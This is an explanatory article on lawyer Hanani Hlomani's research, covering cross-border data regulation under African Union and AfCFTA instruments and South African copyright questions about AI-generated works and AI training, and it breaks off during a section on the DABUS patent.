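# Hanani Hlomani on data governance and AI policy in Africa

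## Hanani Hlomani's work and the African institutions it addresses

Hanani Hlomani is a lawyer who writes on how African states should regulate data, copyright and artificial intelligence. Research ICT Africa (RIA), a think tank in Cape Town that studies digital policy in Africa, lists him as a research fellow. He has argued that African countries need common rules for moving data across their borders, and that these rules should cover more than personal data. He has also argued that copyright law should protect only what humans create, while leaving room to train AI on copyrighted works for research. In his view, AI could help or harm African democracy, depending largely on who controls it and who oversees it. He wrote all the main pieces jointly and shares each position with his co-authors on that piece.

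### From intellectual property to data and AI

Hlomani earned an LLB cum laude at the University of Fort Hare and a master's degree in intellectual property law at the University of Cape Town (UCT), where he stayed for doctoral research in commercial law. He received a Mandela Rhodes Foundation scholarship in 2019. His early jobs had little to do with technology. According to his Research ICT Africa profile, he did research and law reporting for the African Legal Information Institute, the Democratic Governance and Rights Unit and similar bodies, and advised on commercial, entertainment and intellectual property law as an associate at the firm AfriConsult.

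Hlomani moved into data regulation at the University of Cape Town (UCT). According to the contributor notes in *Data Governance and Policy in Africa* (2023), edited by Ndemo, Ndung’u and colleagues, he was writing his doctorate in the research group attached to Caroline Ncube's chair in intellectual property and innovation. Ncube became his co-author on the data study. By 2023 he had also worked on the Data Policy Framework of the African Union (AU), the organisation of 55 African states, and on a model law on the digital economy for the Southern African Development Community (SADC).

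Intellectual property law governs who may copy and reuse a text or an invention. Data law also governs reuse, in this case of records, along with who may hold and move them. A developer who trains an AI system has to deal with both.

RIA's summary of Hlomani's later report on democracy recommends the AU framework as a starting point for governing data. That recommendation comes partly from an insider, since Hlomani worked on the AU project in some capacity.

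The notice for *Decoding the Ballot* (2023), a Stellenbosch University seminar on AI and African democracy, describes him as a law lecturer, legal consultant and researcher at both RIA and the iNtaka Centre for law and technology. The latest dated description of his career, the author note to a February 2024 article, lists him as a research fellow at RIA and a PhD candidate at UCT, working on data regulation and "information disorders", a term that covers misinformation and disinformation. RIA's undated profile also lists the doctorate as in progress. It is unclear whether he has since finished it or moved to another post.

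Research ICT Africa (RIA) works on telecommunications, data and AI governance. It publishes both surveys of how people in African countries get online and what they pay for it, and submissions to legislatures, regulators and the United Nations. Hlomani's writing is closer to the submissions. He and his co-authors read laws and policies and recommend changes, and they do not collect survey data.

### Publications

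The data study came first and has three versions. In February 2022 the African Economic Research Consortium, a research body in Nairobi, published a policy brief, *Data Regulation in Africa* by Ncube and Hlomani (2022). The full working paper, *Data Regulation in Africa* by Hlomani and Ncube (2023), followed a year later. The third version is the fifth chapter of *Data Governance and Policy in Africa*, whose editors wanted to lay a foundation for a continental data framework.

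Hlomani and Ncube say they wrote the working paper in October 2021, sixteen months before it was published. They describe the AU's Data Policy Framework as still in preparation, although the AU had endorsed it a year before the paper appeared. Their survey of African law is best read as describing the law in 2021 rather than at the date on the paper's cover.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Hlomani returned to his original field. With Andrew Rens, a senior researcher at RIA, he prepared slides on South Africa's Copyright Amendment Bill for a presentation on 7 March, probably in 2023, since they mention Microsoft's January 2023 investment in OpenAI. They made much the same case in *Artificial intelligence, copyright infringement and protection*, an opinion article for the South African news outlet Daily Maverick. It probably also dates from 2023, since they treat ChatGPT as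 new and the bill as still before Parliament. In a short RIA brief, *Generative AI and sustainable creativity* (2023), Rens, Msipa and Hlomani explain why copyright should not extend to what AI systems produce. RIA published a companion brief on whether training an AI model on protected works infringes copyright.

Hlomani works on democracy with Scott Timcke, a political economist who leads Research ICT Africa's (RIA's) projects on information disorders and on AI risk. *Decoding the Ballot*, their main text, is a 70-page report on how AI might reshape African democracy. The report's date is unclear. The suggested citation on its web page gives February 2023, but RIA's listing of its work on democracy gives 5 February 2024.

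The later date is almost certainly right. In an article of 16 February 2024, *AI and the Future of Democracy in Africa*, Timcke and Hlomani (2024) call the report a recent study, which would be odd if it were a year old. The cover image on RIA's site is also stored in a folder for February 2024. A Stellenbosch seminar with the same title as the report took place in the second half of 2023, but that only shows that the authors were already presenting the work. The citation most likely has the wrong year, a common slip in a document finished in early February.

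Research ICT Africa also has a page for its report *Considerations for African democrats about AI*, with an image filed in September 2023 and nearly the same statement of purpose. It may be an earlier version of the same report, though the page names no authors.

The report and the article of February 2024 are the latest of these publications. RIA has since published more on the same subjects, often by other authors. *Cross-border data flows in Africa*, by Makumbirofa, Akello and Omar, revisits the data study's questions, and in May 2025 RIA published a policy brief on what must be in place before AI can be useful in African elections. RIA's listings show titles without authors, so Hlomani may have contributed to some of the later work.

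### How African rules are made

The copyright pieces address South Africa's Parliament, which can change the law by passing an amended copyright bill, if the president signs it. The data study and the democracy report mainly address the AU, which mostly cannot make law. The European Union can adopt a regulation, such as its General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, that applies directly in every member state. The AU has no equivalent for data or AI. This matters particularly for the data study, because Hlomani and Ncube use the EU as their benchmark, and the EU's results depend partly on its power to adopt such regulations.

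The AU can adopt treaties and endorse policies. Heads of state first adopt a treaty's text at the AU's Assembly, and each government then decides whether to sign it. Signing signals an intention to join but does not yet bind the country to the whole treaty. To be bound, a state must ratify the treaty by formally consenting to it, usually after a vote in its own parliament, and depositing a document with the AU that records its consent. The treaty enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it, and it legally binds only the states that have done so. In some countries, including South Africa, parliament must generally also write the terms into national law before a court will apply them.

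AU treaties can take years to come into force. The Assembly adopted the Malabo Convention, the AU's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data protection, in Equatorial Guinea in 2014. It needed fifteen ratifications and was still short of them when Hlomani and Ncube wrote in 2021. It came into force in 2023, nine years after adoption. That was unusually slow, but delays are normal. The African Charter on Statistics, which the Assembly adopted in February 2009, took six years.

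The African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) is also a treaty, intended to create a single African market. Its Digital Trade Protocol, which the Assembly adopted in February 2024, governs digital trade, including data transfers between countries. Governments were still negotiating it as an e-commerce protocol when Hlomani and Ncube wrote. The protocol left much of the detail to annexes. The Assembly adopted eight of these on 16 February 2025, including one on cross-border data transfers, according to *Unlocking Data* by the law firm Oraro. The protocol, too, binds only states that ratify it.

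Frameworks and strategies set out principles and recommend laws, but states do not ratify them. Lawyers call them soft law because governments have political reasons to follow them but no court can enforce them. The AU Data Policy Framework, which the AU's Executive Council endorsed in February 2022, is non-binding guidance on how to govern data. The Continental AI Strategy, which the AU endorsed in July 2024, is a non-binding plan for developing and governing AI. All of Hlomani's publications described here predate the strategy.

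One clear advantage of soft law is speed. The AU Commission was still drafting the Data Policy Framework in October 2021, and ministers endorsed it four months later. Comparing this with Malabo's nine years somewhat exaggerates the framework's speed, because endorsement corresponds to a treaty's adoption, not its entry into force. The slow part of a framework comes after endorsement, when each country has to turn the guidance into laws and budgets.

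In its review *Five Takeaways From the 2022 African Union Data Policy Framework* (2022), the African digital rights organisation CIPESA is hopeful about the framework's text but cautious about its implementation. It points to thirty years of AU efforts to harmonise official statistics, which ran short of money and skilled staff, and which too few people inside governments felt were their own. CIPESA expects the framework to face the same obstacles. It also expects political resistance, because governments that shut down the internet during elections, or use cybercrime laws against their critics, may not want what the framework recommends. CIPESA counts the framework's looseness as a strength, since countries can adapt it to their own circumstances.

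Musoni, Karkare and Teevan find in *Cross-border data flows in Africa* that governments often put national agendas first, which makes the continental vision hard to carry out. This is an objection to any proposal that relies on AU guidance alone. It is a weaker objection to treaties, though a government with other priorities can decline to ratify them.

Regional economic communities operate between the AU and its members. They are groups of neighbouring states that cooperate on trade and, increasingly, on digital rules. Several have adopted instruments on data, but not all of these are binding. In 2010 the Economic Community of West African States adopted an act on personal data that binds its members. SADC has worked with model laws, which a government may copy, adapt or ignore, and Hlomani worked on this kind of project. Because a country can belong to more than one community, a regional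 rule does not always make trading across the continent simpler for a business.

Most of the law that companies and citizens deal with day to day is national. Balogun and Adeniran (2024), in *Towards A Sustainable Regional Data Governance Model In Africa*, count 36 African countries with at least some form of data protection or regulation policy in 2024, up from 12 in 2012. Hlomani and Ncube (2021) put the number with rules to protect personal data at about 24 of 55. The two counts may use different criteria, so comparing them is a poor way to measure how many countries legislated between 2021 and 2024, but the growth since 2012 is too large for that difference to explain.

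A data protection authority is the national regulator that enforces a country's data protection law. Its powers vary by country, but it typically hears complaints, investigates organisations that hold personal data and can order them to change what they do. In many countries it also helps decide whether personal data may leave the country, so a continental promise of free data movement depends on its decisions. An authority needs staff, money and some independence from the government it supervises, and a country can pass a data protection law without providing them.

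The authorities' continental network held its 2026 conference in Abidjan. According to Tech & Biz News NG (2026), experts there said the AfCFTA's economic goals depend on unifying the continent's fragmented privacy laws, much as Hlomani and Ncube had argued five years earlier.

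## Moving data across African borders

Hlomani and Ncube argue that data has little value until it reaches someone who can combine it with other data and act on the result. In their view, African laws do little to help data move. Most cover only personal data, and many require companies to keep data in the country or get permission before sending it abroad. This makes trade across borders more expensive, especially for small firms. They conclude that African states should harmonise their laws, write rules for both personal and non-personal data, and let data move unless they have a specific reason to stop it.

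They expect nearly everyone to gain. Shoppers would have more choice, skilled workers could take foreign jobs without emigrating, and companies could run one back office instead of one per country. Some of their evidence comes from the GSMA, the trade body of mobile operators, whose members would save money if governments relaxed the rules. The authors do not estimate how much African countries lose under the current rules. Musoni and colleagues, who largely share their view, cite an estimate that restrictions on data can cut trade output by up to 7%, though this is not a forecast for Africa.

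### What localisation costs

Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country it comes from. In 2017 Rwanda's telecoms regulator fined the mobile operator MTN US$8.5 million for keeping Rwandan customers' data in Uganda and running its IT services from abroad. A company of MTN's size can afford a second data centre, but a start-up with a few hundred customers in each of five countries has to rent storage and pay for legal advice in all five, or operate only in its home country.

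Hlomani and Ncube survey nine countries and find restrictions in all of them, though the rules vary widely. Since 2011 Nigeria's central bank has forbidden companies to route domestic card payments through other countries. Côte d'Ivoire requires the regulator's approval before a firm processes personal data outside the Economic Community of West African States. South Africa lets personal data leave if the recipient will protect it properly or the person consents. Hlomani and Ncube concede that South Africa's law does not explicitly require data to stay in the country, but worry that officials could apply it that way.

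Their case is much stronger against Nigeria's kind of rule than against South Africa's, because a condition that a company can meet with a well-drafted contract burdens it far less than a ban. AU policy draws the same distinction. According to Musoni and colleagues, its instruments discourage strict localisation and accept transfers under clear conditions.

In *Data policies in Africa*, Ferracane and González Ugarte count 46 African economies that restrict data transfers, either by requiring local processing or by setting conditions. None did so before this century. The total of 46 is higher than the 36 countries with data protection rules in 2024, probably because banking and telecoms rules also restrict transfers.

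### Where personal data begins

Non-personal data is data that doesn't identify anyone, either because it never did, like weather readings and share prices, or because someone has removed every identifying detail. Hlomani and Ncube want lighter rules for it than for personal data. To apply those rules, a company has to know which kind of data it holds, which is often hard to tell.

The authors illustrate the problem with the Breyer case, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2016. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites keeping visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. The government could not identify a visitor from the address alone, but the visitor's internet provider could. The court held that the address was personal data in the government's hands if the government had a legal way to get the provider's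 information.

Hlomani and Ncube read the Breyer ruling as covering any information that a third party's records could tie to a person, which is somewhat too broad. The court asked whether the holder had means of identifying the person that it was reasonably likely to use, and excluded cases where doing so would be illegal or take disproportionate effort. Still, under the ruling the same file can be personal data for one company and not for another, and its status can change when a new source of information appears.

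A hypothetical delivery firm in Nairobi records the position and speed of its vans every thirty seconds, under van numbers and without names. It wants to send the file to a company in Kampala that predicts traffic jams. The firm also keeps a roster of who drove which van, and anyone with both the file and the roster can see when a particular driver was speeding or parked outside a clinic. The records are therefore personal data when the firm holds them, and probably also when the Kampala company does, if it can lawfully get the roster. The firm could avoid identifying drivers by sending only average speeds for each road and hour, provided enough vans use each road, but this would make the data less useful.

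A small firm without a lawyer will tend to treat all its data as personal. Similarly, Hlomani and Ncube warn that if a country's law does not provide for non-personal data, that data may end up under the restrictions meant for personal data. This has happened in Senegal, where Musoni and colleagues found that the data protection authority applies the law so strictly that even non-personal data needs authorisation.

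A separate law would not remove the difficulty, however. The authors' example of valuable non-personal data is live traffic navigation, which they say could save up to 730 million hours of travel and €20 billion in labour costs. But navigation services usually locate traffic using data from the phones of people on the road.

Their proposals on open data have the same problem. Open data is data, mostly from public bodies, that anyone may use and reuse. The authors recommend publishing it to common standards, such as the General Transit Feed Specification, a format developed by Google in which transport agencies publish routes and timetables. Because the format is shared, any programmer can build a trip planner without negotiating with each agency, and a newcomer can compete with an established company. The authors list linkability, the ease of combining different datasets, among the benefits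 of such standards. Easy linking is useful for bus timetables, but it also makes it easier to identify people in a dataset that doesn't name them. The authors do not discuss this conflict. A publisher would have to check what other data is available before releasing a dataset, and repeat the check as more data comes out.

### Borrowing from the European Union

The EU wrote a separate regulation for non-personal data, which it adopted in 2018. Hlomani and Ncube give it four aims:

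- Any organisation should be able to store and process non-personal data anywhere in the EU.
- Public authorities should keep their access to data for regulatory purposes, even when it is in another member state or in the cloud.
- Professional users should be able to switch cloud providers easily, with the industry writing codes of conduct to make this possible.
- Security requirements that already bind a business should continue to bind it when it moves data across a border.

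The guarantee that public authorities can access data may be the most useful one for Africa. A central bank that can inspect records held abroad has much less reason to require that they stay in the country.

The authors draw three lessons from the EU. The first is that non-personal data is also worth regulating, the second is that data produces value only when it moves, and the third is that one strategy with several laws is better than one large law, because legislators can amend a part without disturbing the rest. The AU's own history supports the third lesson. The Malabo Convention put electronic commerce, data protection, cybersecurity and cybercrime into a single treaty, and Musoni and colleagues identify its breadth as one of its shortcomings.

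Hlomani and Ncube cite the many countries that have copied the EU's approach as evidence that it works. This evidence is weak, because African countries copied mainly the EU's law on personal data, and some did so under pressure. Nigeria, for instance, hurried its data protection law through because of conditions attached to European loans, according to Musoni and colleagues.

The larger problem is enforcement. The EU's regulation on non-personal data forbids governments to require local storage except for reasons of public security. If a government keeps such a rule, the European Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, whose rulings are binding. A European board also coordinates the national data protection authorities. The AU has no equivalent. Governments that ignore its data policies face no serious consequences, and Musoni and colleagues found that many governments regard AU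 institutions as toothless. They recommend a continental data protection body modelled on the European board, but member states would have to agree to give it real powers.

National courts can help govern cross-border data transfers. A Nigerian court struck down the government's list of approved destinations for personal data because some of the countries on it, including Mozambique, had no data protection law. But the ruling stopped transfers, and most litigation will probably do the same as long as national laws focus mainly on protection.

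Some of Hlomani and Ncube's recommendations need no central enforcer. They want governments to fund competent data protection authorities and negotiate mutual assistance agreements, in which each country promises to protect data to a similar standard and help prosecute cross-border cybercrime. They suspect that African states legislate separately partly because of mutual distrust, and such agreements could build trust. But linking all 55 AU members in pairs would take 1,485 agreements, so at some point a single treaty becomes more practical.

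### The case for keeping data at home

Musoni and colleagues spoke to more than 60 officials, experts and business people, and visited Nigeria, Senegal and Mozambique, to find out why governments endorse the free movement of data at the AU but restrict it at home. The European Commission, which promotes its own data policies in Africa, paid for the study, but the authors report the opposing view at some length.

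One reason is the fear of "data colonialism". Foreign companies collect African data, build products with it and sell them back, while the profits and tax revenue go elsewhere. Governments also want legal control. Senegal's former president wanted data about the country's people to stay where Senegalese law applies. Nigeria hoped that local storage rules would create business for its own technology firms, and now hopes to sell data storage to its neighbours. Mozambique's national biotechnology centre keeps its data in the country regardless of cost, to protect confidentiality and intellectual property. Views differ even within the AU, whose development agency published a white paper in 2024 that encourages local data centres as a way to depend less on foreign ones.

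Hlomani and Ncube respond mainly with arguments about security. They argue that a server's safety depends on encryption and access controls and little on its location, and that large cloud companies have more security expertise than most African organisations. They are largely right about protection against hackers. But they go too far in suggesting that free movement of data makes security problems less likely, since they accept elsewhere that moving data carries considerable risks. Their argument also doesn't help a government worried about jurisdiction, because the location of a server and the nationality of its owner help determine which country's police and courts can demand the data.

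A better reply is that storing data locally often doesn't give a country control over it. Senegal opened a national data centre in 2021 with Chinese finance and Huawei equipment, but has moved little public data into it. Mozambique's data centre was running at about half its capacity when Musoni and colleagues wrote. Data, unlike oil, also isn't used up when a country shares it. Hlomani and Ncube do recommend some limits on moving data. Under what they call data specificity, each country names the kinds of data that may not leave.

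The authors want data to move freely both within Africa and worldwide, but large foreign companies are best placed to profit from worldwide movement. The argument for free movement is more convincing for transfers between African countries, where a small firm in Lusaka stands to gain as much as anyone.

Some of the gap between AU policy and national law has more ordinary causes. Ministries do not communicate with each other, and notice of AU consultations can reach the responsible one late. Most of Africa's data and trade goes to partners outside the continent, so governments have more reason to match European rules than their neighbours'. Continental negotiations are also slow, and countries pass their own laws while they wait. Musoni and colleagues count at least 34 countries that had data protection laws, and 22 that had data protection authorities, before the Malabo Convention took effect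 in 2023. South Africa already had its own law and saw little urgency in ratifying the convention.

### What the AU has agreed since 2021

The Malabo Convention provides a common minimum for personal data. States that ratify it must base their laws on six principles, including consent, lawful processing, accuracy and confidentiality. People get the right to know who holds data about them, to see it, to object to its use and to have it corrected or erased. The convention also requires states to criminalize attacks on computer systems, protect critical infrastructure and help each other with investigations. Hlomani and Ncube call it a baseline and point out that its privacy provisions do little for non-personal data. Only 15 countries have ratified it, according to Brookings' *Realizing Africa's digital trade potential under the AfCFTA*. Musoni and colleagues list Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria and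 South Africa among the countries that had not ratified it by 2024.

The AU Data Policy Framework of 2022 comes closer to what Hlomani and Ncube wanted. It covers both kinds of data and encourages governments to weigh the costs of localisation against the benefits. Vellum's *What will cross border transfers on the African continent look like* explains that the framework describes three possible regimes for cross-border data and leaves each government to choose according to its own economy and priorities. That makes it easy to endorse but does little to harmonise national rules. RIA helped develop the framework and Hlomani worked on it, so its resemblance to Hlomani and Ncube's proposals is not independent support for them. The African Union (2024) later added guidelines on data in digital trade, in line with the framework.

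The African Union's Digital Trade Protocol to the *Agreement Establishing the African Continental Free Trade Area* turns much of this into treaty law. Article 20 requires states to allow data, including personal data, to cross borders for digital trade. Article 22 forbids them to make local servers a condition of doing business. Each state must also have a law protecting personal data and publish open government data in machine-readable form "to the extent possible".

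A state may depart from either main rule for a "legitimate public policy objective" or to protect essential security interests, so long as it does not discriminate unfairly and restricts no more than it needs to. This exception is wider than the EU's. The protocol also excludes most data held by or for governments, so Senegal could keep requiring public bodies to use its national data centre.

If the protocol had bound Rwanda, Uganda and South Africa, where MTN is based, in 2017, Rwanda would have had to show in the MTN case that its storage rule served a legitimate purpose and that no less restrictive rule would achieve it. The telecoms regulator might have managed this, for example by arguing that it needed quick access to the records. But a government would have had to take up MTN's complaint, because only states can use the protocol's dispute procedure.

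The protocol's annex on data transfers, included in the AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Annexes* (2025), expressly covers non-personal data. It also requires states to align their data protection laws with a common set of principles, which is the harmonisation that Hlomani and Ncube asked for.

The annex's exceptions are broad. Under the protocol, the annex was to set out the legitimate public policy objectives, but it lists security, public order, morals and health only as examples, so a government can still cite others. States may restrict "sensitive" personal data more tightly, a category that includes financial data and anything else whose release would harm a person. Most of a mobile payments company's customer data could qualify, although the customer's consent is enough to allow its transfer abroad.

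Another exception repeats the problem that Hlomani and Ncube set out to solve. It lets a state restrict transfers of any data, personal or not, to a country without an adequate law on personal data. Read literally, this allows a government to withhold rainfall records from a neighbour because the neighbour has no privacy law. The annex also forbids restrictions that go further than necessary, so such a ban would be hard to defend, but someone would have to challenge it.

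Sandra Makumbirofa, who co-wrote RIA's later study of data flows, is more critical of the protocol as a whole. In *Trade, secrecy and loss*, she calls its data provisions incoherent and objects that governments negotiated it in secret. Abdulquadir (2026) is more hopeful. In *Cross-Border Data Flows and Digital Trade Integration in Africa*, he compares the laws of Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa with the protocol and its annex and finds few deep legal conflicts. The differences he finds are mainly in regulatory methods, institutional capacity and order of implementation. If he is right, African countries may need compatible laws more than identical ones. But these three countries are among the continent's larger economies, and the result may not hold for countries that have yet to pass a law.

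The protocol is not yet binding. It takes effect 30 days after the 22nd ratification, as Chitongo (2026) explains in *AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol*, and in early December 2026 he still described its value to small firms as dependent on ratification. The number of ratifications is unclear but appears to be very low. In July, a forum in Lagos put faster ratification at the top of its demands, according to the AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action* (2026). In September, Africa Intelligence's *AfCFTA steps up efforts to secure support for its second phase* (2026) reported that the free trade organisation's "key protocols" had yet to receive their first ratifications, and that the organisation hoped Ghana and Kenya would help.

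States have five years after the protocol enters into force to align their laws with it. Even if the 22nd ratification came in January 2027, the deadline would fall in 2032, more than ten years after Hlomani and Ncube finished their paper.

### Data for training AI

Hlomani and Ncube, writing a year before ChatGPT's release, mention AI mainly as a source of non-personal data. AI developers also need data to train their systems, and one African country may not have enough. Musoni and colleagues think pooling data across borders could make it possible to build African models for particular sectors. The Continental AI Strategy also calls for states to share non-personal data and proposes a regional instrument to govern this sharing.

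Suppose a developer wants to train a model to recognise crop diseases, using photographs from farms in Senegal, Nigeria and Mozambique. A photograph of a leaf is not personal data, but it becomes personal data if the file includes the farmer's name or the exact position of the field. Under the rules in late 2024, the developer might have needed authorisation in Senegal even for photographs that contained no personal data. The farmers' details could have left Nigeria with the farmers' consent, or if the recipient was bound to protect them. Mozambique was still drafting its data protection law, so its neighbours could have been reluctant to send personal data there.

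The protocol would help with some of this. Senegal would have to justify its authorisation requirement. The annex on emerging technologies applies the transfer rules to AI, and the annex on data transfers commits states to setting open data standards that give African researchers and entrepreneurs easier access to non-personal data. But these rules cover digital trade, so a company selling the crop model would probably qualify, while a university sharing the same photographs for research might not.

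Permission to move data is also of little use to developers if the data is poor or they can't afford it. Musoni and colleagues found that much government data in Africa is outdated or unreliable, and that Nigeria's official statistics were still based on a 2006 census. Nigeria's identity agency and Senegal's statistics office charge for access because their governments underfund them.

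## Copyright in works made by AI and in the works used to train it

The law may allow a developer to move a file across a border but not to copy what is in it. Someone owns the copyright in most photographs, articles and songs, and training an AI system usually involves copying them. In their Daily Maverick article, Hlomani, who studied intellectual property law, and Andrew Rens ask how copyright should treat this copying and the text and images that AI systems produce.

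The article probably dates from 2023, because it describes South Africa's Copyright Amendment Bill as still under debate in Parliament, which sent the bill to the president on 29 February 2024.

Hlomani and Rens ask whether AI outputs deserve copyright, whether they infringe the works they draw on, and whether they count as creative. They call the law unclear, but go on to argue for fairly definite answers. Their case against copyright in outputs has four steps:

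- Copyright needs a human author. ChatGPT's makers did not write the code that produces its text, because the system developed that code in training, and its users only supply a prompt.
- Copyright also needs originality, which the authors take to include creativity. A system that assembles text by probability, from other people's texts, has none.
- Someone who edits an output heavily can earn copyright, but only in what that person contributed.
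- Denying copyright to everything else would give people less reason to generate substitutes for artists' work.

They ask two questions about infringement, whether the developer had permission to train on a work and whether the output reproduces enough of it. In their slides, Rens and Hlomani say outputs infringe "very very rarely" and that existing law can deal with those cases. The article gives a more pessimistic view, because an artist may have to sue in another country, which is slow and expensive.

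### Who counts as an author

The article does not mention South Africa's rule on computer-generated works, which Parliament added to the *Copyright Act of 1978* in 1992. If a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work, or a computer program, the author is whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Read literally, the rule does not require that person to have written or drawn anything.

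*Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, a guide for practitioners (Barreiro, du Plessis and colleagues, 2025), treats an AI image as a computer-generated work and whoever entered the prompt as arguably its author. The law firm Werksmans also thinks AI content could qualify for copyright if a human directed the process. The company that built the system might claim authorship instead, since it arranged much more of what the image required than the user did.

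Singh (2025) reports in *Whose Work is it Anyway?* that no South African court has decided whether copyright protects works made by AI. Singh contrasts the United States, where courts and the Copyright Office have refused protection for lack of a human author, with the United Kingdom, which protects such works. Hlomani and Rens's claim that AI texts fall outside copyright is therefore a defensible reading of the Act, but they present it as more settled than it is.

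In a longer text, *Written submissions on aspects of the Copyright Amendment Bill*, Rens, Msipa and Hlomani asked the Western Cape's provincial parliament to support inserting "natural" before "person" in this provision and in five other parts of the definition of an author. That change alone would achieve little, because a designer typing a prompt is a natural person. It would also prevent a production company from being the author of a film it made the arrangements for, which is possible at present.

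Another clause they proposed would have most of the effect. It limits copyright to the products of a natural person's skill, effort and creativity. Under this clause, prompting a system and then selecting, filtering or sequencing its outputs would not be enough to earn copyright. Anyone claiming copyright in a disputed work would have to prove the human contribution, so an illustrator wrongly accused of using AI would need sketches or drafts to prove the work was their own.

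### What originality requires

Hlomani and Rens describe South Africa's originality test as "sweat of the brow", a label for tests that reward effort. They add that a work must be creative, and cite Moneyweb v Media24, a 2016 High Court case in which Moneyweb sued over business news articles on Media24's site Fin24 that drew on seven of Moneyweb's own.

In *Moneyweb (Pty) Limited v Media 24 Limited*, Judge Berger said that "creativity is not required to make a work original". The author must not have copied the work, and making it must have taken more than a trivial degree of skill, judgment or labour. Berger also found the phrase "sweat of the brow" imprecise. Time and effort count, but the author must also apply their mind and do more than copy mechanically.

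This removes one of the article's main grounds for denying copyright to AI outputs. Berger accepted that an author can use existing material and still produce something original, so the argument that AI outputs derive from existing works is not decisive either. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Copying where do you draw the line* quotes a section of the Act under which a work does not become ineligible for copyright merely because making it infringed copyright in another work.

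Hlomani and Rens could have made better use of the requirement that authors apply their minds. A user who types "a lion at sunset" and keeps the first result contributes almost no skill or labour, but someone who spends a week rewriting prompts contributes more, and it is hard to say why none of that work should count under Berger's test. The rule on computer-generated works fits awkwardly with this test, since a person can arrange for a work to exist without thinking much about its content.

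The case also shows how hard originality can be to prove. Moneyweb proved originality for three of the seven articles and infringement of one. One of its reporters had attended a press conference, taken notes and asked questions, but Berger could not tell how much of her article was her own and how much repeated what she had heard or read. He therefore found that Moneyweb had not proved the article original. An AI user without a record of prompts and changes would probably face the same difficulty.

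### An image half redrawn by hand

Suppose a designer in Durban needs a poster for a jazz festival. She prompts an image generator, picks one of forty results, and redraws the musicians by hand but keeps the generated skyline behind them.

Under Hlomani and Rens's rule, she has copyright only in the musicians, so a rival could print the skyline on T-shirts without asking her. Her choice among forty images gives her no copyright under the wording that Rens and colleagues proposed. If she merely traced the generated musicians, she may have no copyright at all. In a dispute she would also have to prove which half is hers, so she should keep the original file.

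She would probably do better under the current law. Berger treated originality as a question about the whole work, and redrawing half a poster takes skill, so a court might well protect all of it. When he considered how much Fin24 had taken, he also thought it irrelevant whether Moneyweb had got the copied part from elsewhere. By that reasoning, even a rival who took only the skyline might infringe. Hlomani and Rens present their proposal as a clarification, but in a case like this it could remove protection the designer now has.

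### Whether artists would gain

Denying copyright to AI-made works matters to buyers who need to stop others from copying. A studio that plans to sell toys of a cartoon character has a good reason to pay a human to draw it. A bakery that wants a picture for a flyer does not mind if another bakery uses the same one, so it will buy the cheap AI image whether or not anyone owns it. Without copyright, that image may become even cheaper. The proposal would therefore give little help to illustrators who depend on small, routine commissions.

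The argument's own proponents say copyright is unlikely to be what motivates AI developers, which weakens their case. Rens and colleagues add that many of these companies make their money by charging for heavy use. If so, taking copyright away will not slow them down, though it could still discourage customers who want exclusive rights in what they generate. In Research ICT Africa's *Intellectual property policy for Just AI in Africa*, which Rens wrote alone in 2025, he blames easy access to low-cost outputs for threatening demand for human work, and that is mainly a problem of price.

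The submission gives two better reasons to deny copyright, neither of which depends on artists winning back customers. Granting it would give developers a windfall built on artists' work. Companies would also fight to keep these rights once they held them, so a mistake would be hard to reverse.

Recent South African scholarship is more open to protecting work made with AI. Singh suggests that the law may need to specify how much human input makes a user an author, and that it may be time to encourage and protect AI creations. Mareka (2025), in *Copyright Policy Considerations for Botswana and South Africa*, wants policy to preserve the market for artists whatever tools they use. Mareka also cites the American scholar Matthew Sag's expectation that extensive prompting may one day qualify for copyright. Under the rule that Hlomani and his colleagues proposed, an artist who works mainly through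 prompts would not get copyright.

Mareka would prefer that artists be paid for the use of their work in training. Collecting societies, which gather royalties on behalf of their members, would use metadata and watermarks to trace members' works in training data and then claim compensation. Artists would then receive money even if buyers kept choosing cheap images. But Mareka concedes that the societies in both countries would need much greater technical ability, and developers often do not disclose what they trained on.

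### Training on protected works

South Africa's current copyright exception, fair dealing, permits unauthorised use only for a closed list of purposes. It is unclear whether training an AI system infringes copyright. Rens and colleagues argue that this uncertainty favours large companies, which can risk a lawsuit, while researchers and small firms are deterred. Asking permission is rarely practical, since finding the owners of even a thousand images is hard and many datasets contain millions. Terms of service also let large technology companies use their users' pictures and posts.

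Rens, Hlomani and Msipa (2023), in *Clarifying copyright to enable AI research in Africa*, add that AI trained in the global North leaves Africa out of its data and outputs. They want African countries to state clearly in their copyright laws that AI training is allowed. Their argument about legal risk is persuasive, because an unclear law deters the local developers they hope to encourage.

Rens and colleagues are less convincing when they warn that a blanket ban on training with copyrighted works could block research on how proteins fold. A protein's structure is a fact, and copyright does not cover facts, as they themselves point out about weather data. Broadcast archives are a better example. *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation and computational research* examines the risk that researchers infringe copyright when they use data held by public broadcasters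 in South Africa and Nigeria.

The article proposes a flexible exception that would allow AI training for "important research", unless the use would unfairly affect creative works. Rens and colleagues think section 12A of the bill is already close to such an exception. The section would introduce fair use, under which a court weighs several factors to decide whether an unauthorised use is fair. They would add "informational analysis", which includes AI training, to the section's mention of research.

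The submission's main example of unfair use is training a system to imitate an artist's style. It says section 12A would not allow someone to train on a single artist's works for this purpose. For this it relies on a 2022 opinion from Israel's justice ministry, which does not bind a South African court. The example also leaves out the most common case, in which a general image generator trained on millions of pictures can imitate a particular illustrator on request, although nobody singled out her work in training. Copyright offers her little help against the imitation itself, because it protects particular works and not a style.

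Critics of the bill object to the flexibility that Hlomani and Rens want. An opinion article in the Mail & Guardian argues that open-ended fair use weakens authors, and that American technology companies have used it to justify training on works without permission. Mareka would allow free access for non-commercial research and require payment for commercial training. Hlomani and Rens do not say whether a company developing a product is doing important research, but the submission mentions entrepreneurs alongside researchers, which suggests that it often would be.

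### The DABUS patent

Patent law raises a similar question about inventors. In 2021 South Africa's patent office granted a patent that named an AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of a food container. Thaldar and Naidoo (2021), in *AI inventorship*, explain that the system's creator, the American entrepreneur Stephen Thaler, applied as owner. The European and American patent offices had rejected the same application in 2020.

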